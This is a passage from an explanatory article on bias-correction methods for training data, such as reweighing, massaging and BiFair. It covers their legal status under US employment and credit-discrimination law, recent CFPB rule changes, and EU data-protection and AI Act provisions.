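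Ozdayi and colleagues also developed BiFair, which uses only the known groups instead of guessing the rest. It trains the classifier for two steps on weighted data, measures the gap on the records with known groups, adjusts the weight of every training record to reduce that gap, and repeats. With 0.1% of the groups known, it left a gap of 22.3 points on Census Income, about three points less than reweighing with guessed groups.

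### Ricci and the design of a test

American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex) from disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms one group without a legitimate justification. Kamiran and Calders cite anti-discrimination laws as a reason to correct training data, and they consider it illegal to use an ordinary classifier trained on discriminatory records. But a correction that uses race or sex could itself be disparate treatment.

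The leading case on this conflict is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, decided 5–4 by the Supreme Court in 2009. In New Haven, Connecticut, 118 firefighters took promotion exams, and no Black candidate scored high enough to be considered for the vacancies. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued and won. The Court held that discarding results because of the candidates' race is disparate treatment, unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

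The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Massaging and reweighing normally happen at this design stage, before the model has assessed any new applicant. But the Court did not say whether an employer may design a test by weighting past records according to race. No American court appears to have ruled on either method, so the arguments below come from scholars and are not settled law.

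Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, conclude from *Ricci* that developers should address discrimination when they design a system, because later changes carry more legal risk. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that an employer may also revise a biased model for future applicants. New Haven upset the expectations of people who had already taken the exam, whereas future applicants have no claim to be judged by the old model. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim adds that many race-conscious steps to remove bias are not preferences, so they need no special justification. Bent (2020) argues in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* that such corrections should survive a challenge under *Ricci* even if they count as affirmative action.

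Ho and Xiang (2020) are more doubtful. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, they warn that courts would probably treat many fairness methods as affirmative action, and that the Supreme Court's university admissions cases had rejected fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. Reweighing by race assigns such weights, though to past records rather than applicants. Ho and Xiang see a better legal basis in cases on government contracts, which allowed numerical remedies for an institution's own past discrimination. An organisation relying on those cases would need evidence of that discrimination, and a gap between groups in its records would not be enough.

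All these articles came out before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling strengthens the doubters' case, although it did not concern employment law or training data.

Leaving race or sex out of the final decision may not settle the matter either. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, 2018) shows that a model trained this way can use other attributes as substitutes. In its hiring example, hair length has nothing to do with the job, but women tend to have longer hair. The corrected model therefore favours long-haired applicants, which helps some men and harms short-haired women. A defender of the model can say that it treats people with the same attributes alike, but a critic can reply that the developer used sex to decide how much those attributes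 count.

The case for correction seems strongest when an employer can show that particular labels are wrong, because the employer is then fixing inaccurate data. If the labels are right and the groups differ for other reasons, the same correction looks much more like preferential treatment.

### Changing a label or a weight

No statute or ruling appears to distinguish changing a label from changing a weight. Both methods use group membership to decide how a record influences the model, and neither changes what happened to the person in the record, but the legal arguments against them differ somewhat.

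Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests because of race or sex. If the training labels are test results, massaging comes closer to the wording of this ban than reweighing does, because massaging changes some of the results. A defender of massaging could answer that the ban concerns the selection of applicants, while the altered labels belong to people whose applications are already closed. Bent argues that fairness corrections should be upheld under this provision too.

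The objection to numerical weights for race applies more strongly to reweighing. Massaging uses no such weights, but it still sorts people by race before it selects which labels to change, so this difference is unlikely to protect a developer from a claim that the method classifies people by race. With either method, the developer should work on a copy of the data, since a massaged label is a false record of what happened.

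### What American lenders may collect and use

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. But mortgage lenders and many lenders to small businesses must collect some of this information for monitoring. Lenders may also ask for it to test their own compliance, if they tell applicants that they don't have to answer.

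A lender that has group data isn't necessarily allowed to train on them. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not take race or sex into account in "any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants". It also may not use data in the evaluation that it may hold only for a self-test. The wording is broad enough to cover a scoring system whose developers used race to set the training weights, although one could argue that a model without race as an input doesn't take race into account.

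This is a problem for the small-sample approach. Ozdayi and colleagues think a developer could realistically know a few people's groups, because testing a model for fairness requires such data, and they cite the lending exception for compliance tests. But that exception allows a lender to measure a gap between groups, and probably doesn't allow it to use the same information to reweigh its training data.

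### Disparate impact since April 2025

An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to do so in their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so employees can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal employment law.

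In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact from the rules that implement the 1974 act on credit discrimination. The agency argued that the act's text does not mention effects. The earlier rule had relied on 1970s congressional reports that supported looking at the effects of lenders' practices. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing but has never decided whether they apply under the credit act.

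The amended rules still cover neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic, if someone designs or applies them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. This wording could arguably cover a lender that reweighs its data by race to raise one group's approval rate, if the resulting model uses postcodes to produce that effect. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders also may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes. Federal credit rules thus give lenders less reason than before to correct an unintended gap, and correcting it by race still carries legal risk.

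Two organisations sued over the rule in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

State rules may pull lenders the other way. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes lenders' argument that the state pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. Reweighing by race would be one such choice. A lender would take less risk by searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, without using anyone's race in training, though it would still need race data or estimates to measure the gap.

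### European data protection rules

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list. An employer therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis to reweigh applicants by sex, but to reweigh them by ethnicity it must also qualify for an exception to the ban.

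The ban would very likely also cover a model's estimate of a person's ethnicity. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ban covers information from which someone can deduce a sensitive characteristic, and in 2023 that it applies whether or not the information is correct.

The AI Act of 2024 created a legal basis for using sensitive data against bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. These include many systems for selecting job applicants or assessing credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which took effect on July 27, 2026. It extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may process sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and must meet these conditions:

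- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits reuse, applies strong security and controls access.
- No other party receives or can access the sensitive data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

Reweighing and massaging both seem to count as correcting bias. But if 1% of the records work almost as well as all of them, as the small-sample results suggest, developers will find it hard to argue that collecting everyone's ethnicity is strictly necessary. They could start with a sample and collect more only if tests show that the sample isn't enough.

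The weights from reweighing can also reveal a person's ethnicity after the employer deletes that column. In the table of ten, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, a hired applicant has a weight of 2.4 if non-native and 0.72 if native, so anyone who sees the label and the weight can work out the applicant's group. The employer should therefore delete the weights too, and probably can't send them to an outside company for training. A massaged file reveals group membership in this way only to someone who can compare it with the original labels.

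Mondaq reported that data protection authorities raised concerns about this wider permission when the European Commission proposed it. As of July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data but doesn't settle whether a particular correction complies with equality law. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for jobs where they were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference that left room to consider each candidate individually. Those rules governed choices between actual candidates, whereas massaging and reweighing change a model's training data, so neither judgment directly settles whether these methods are lawful.
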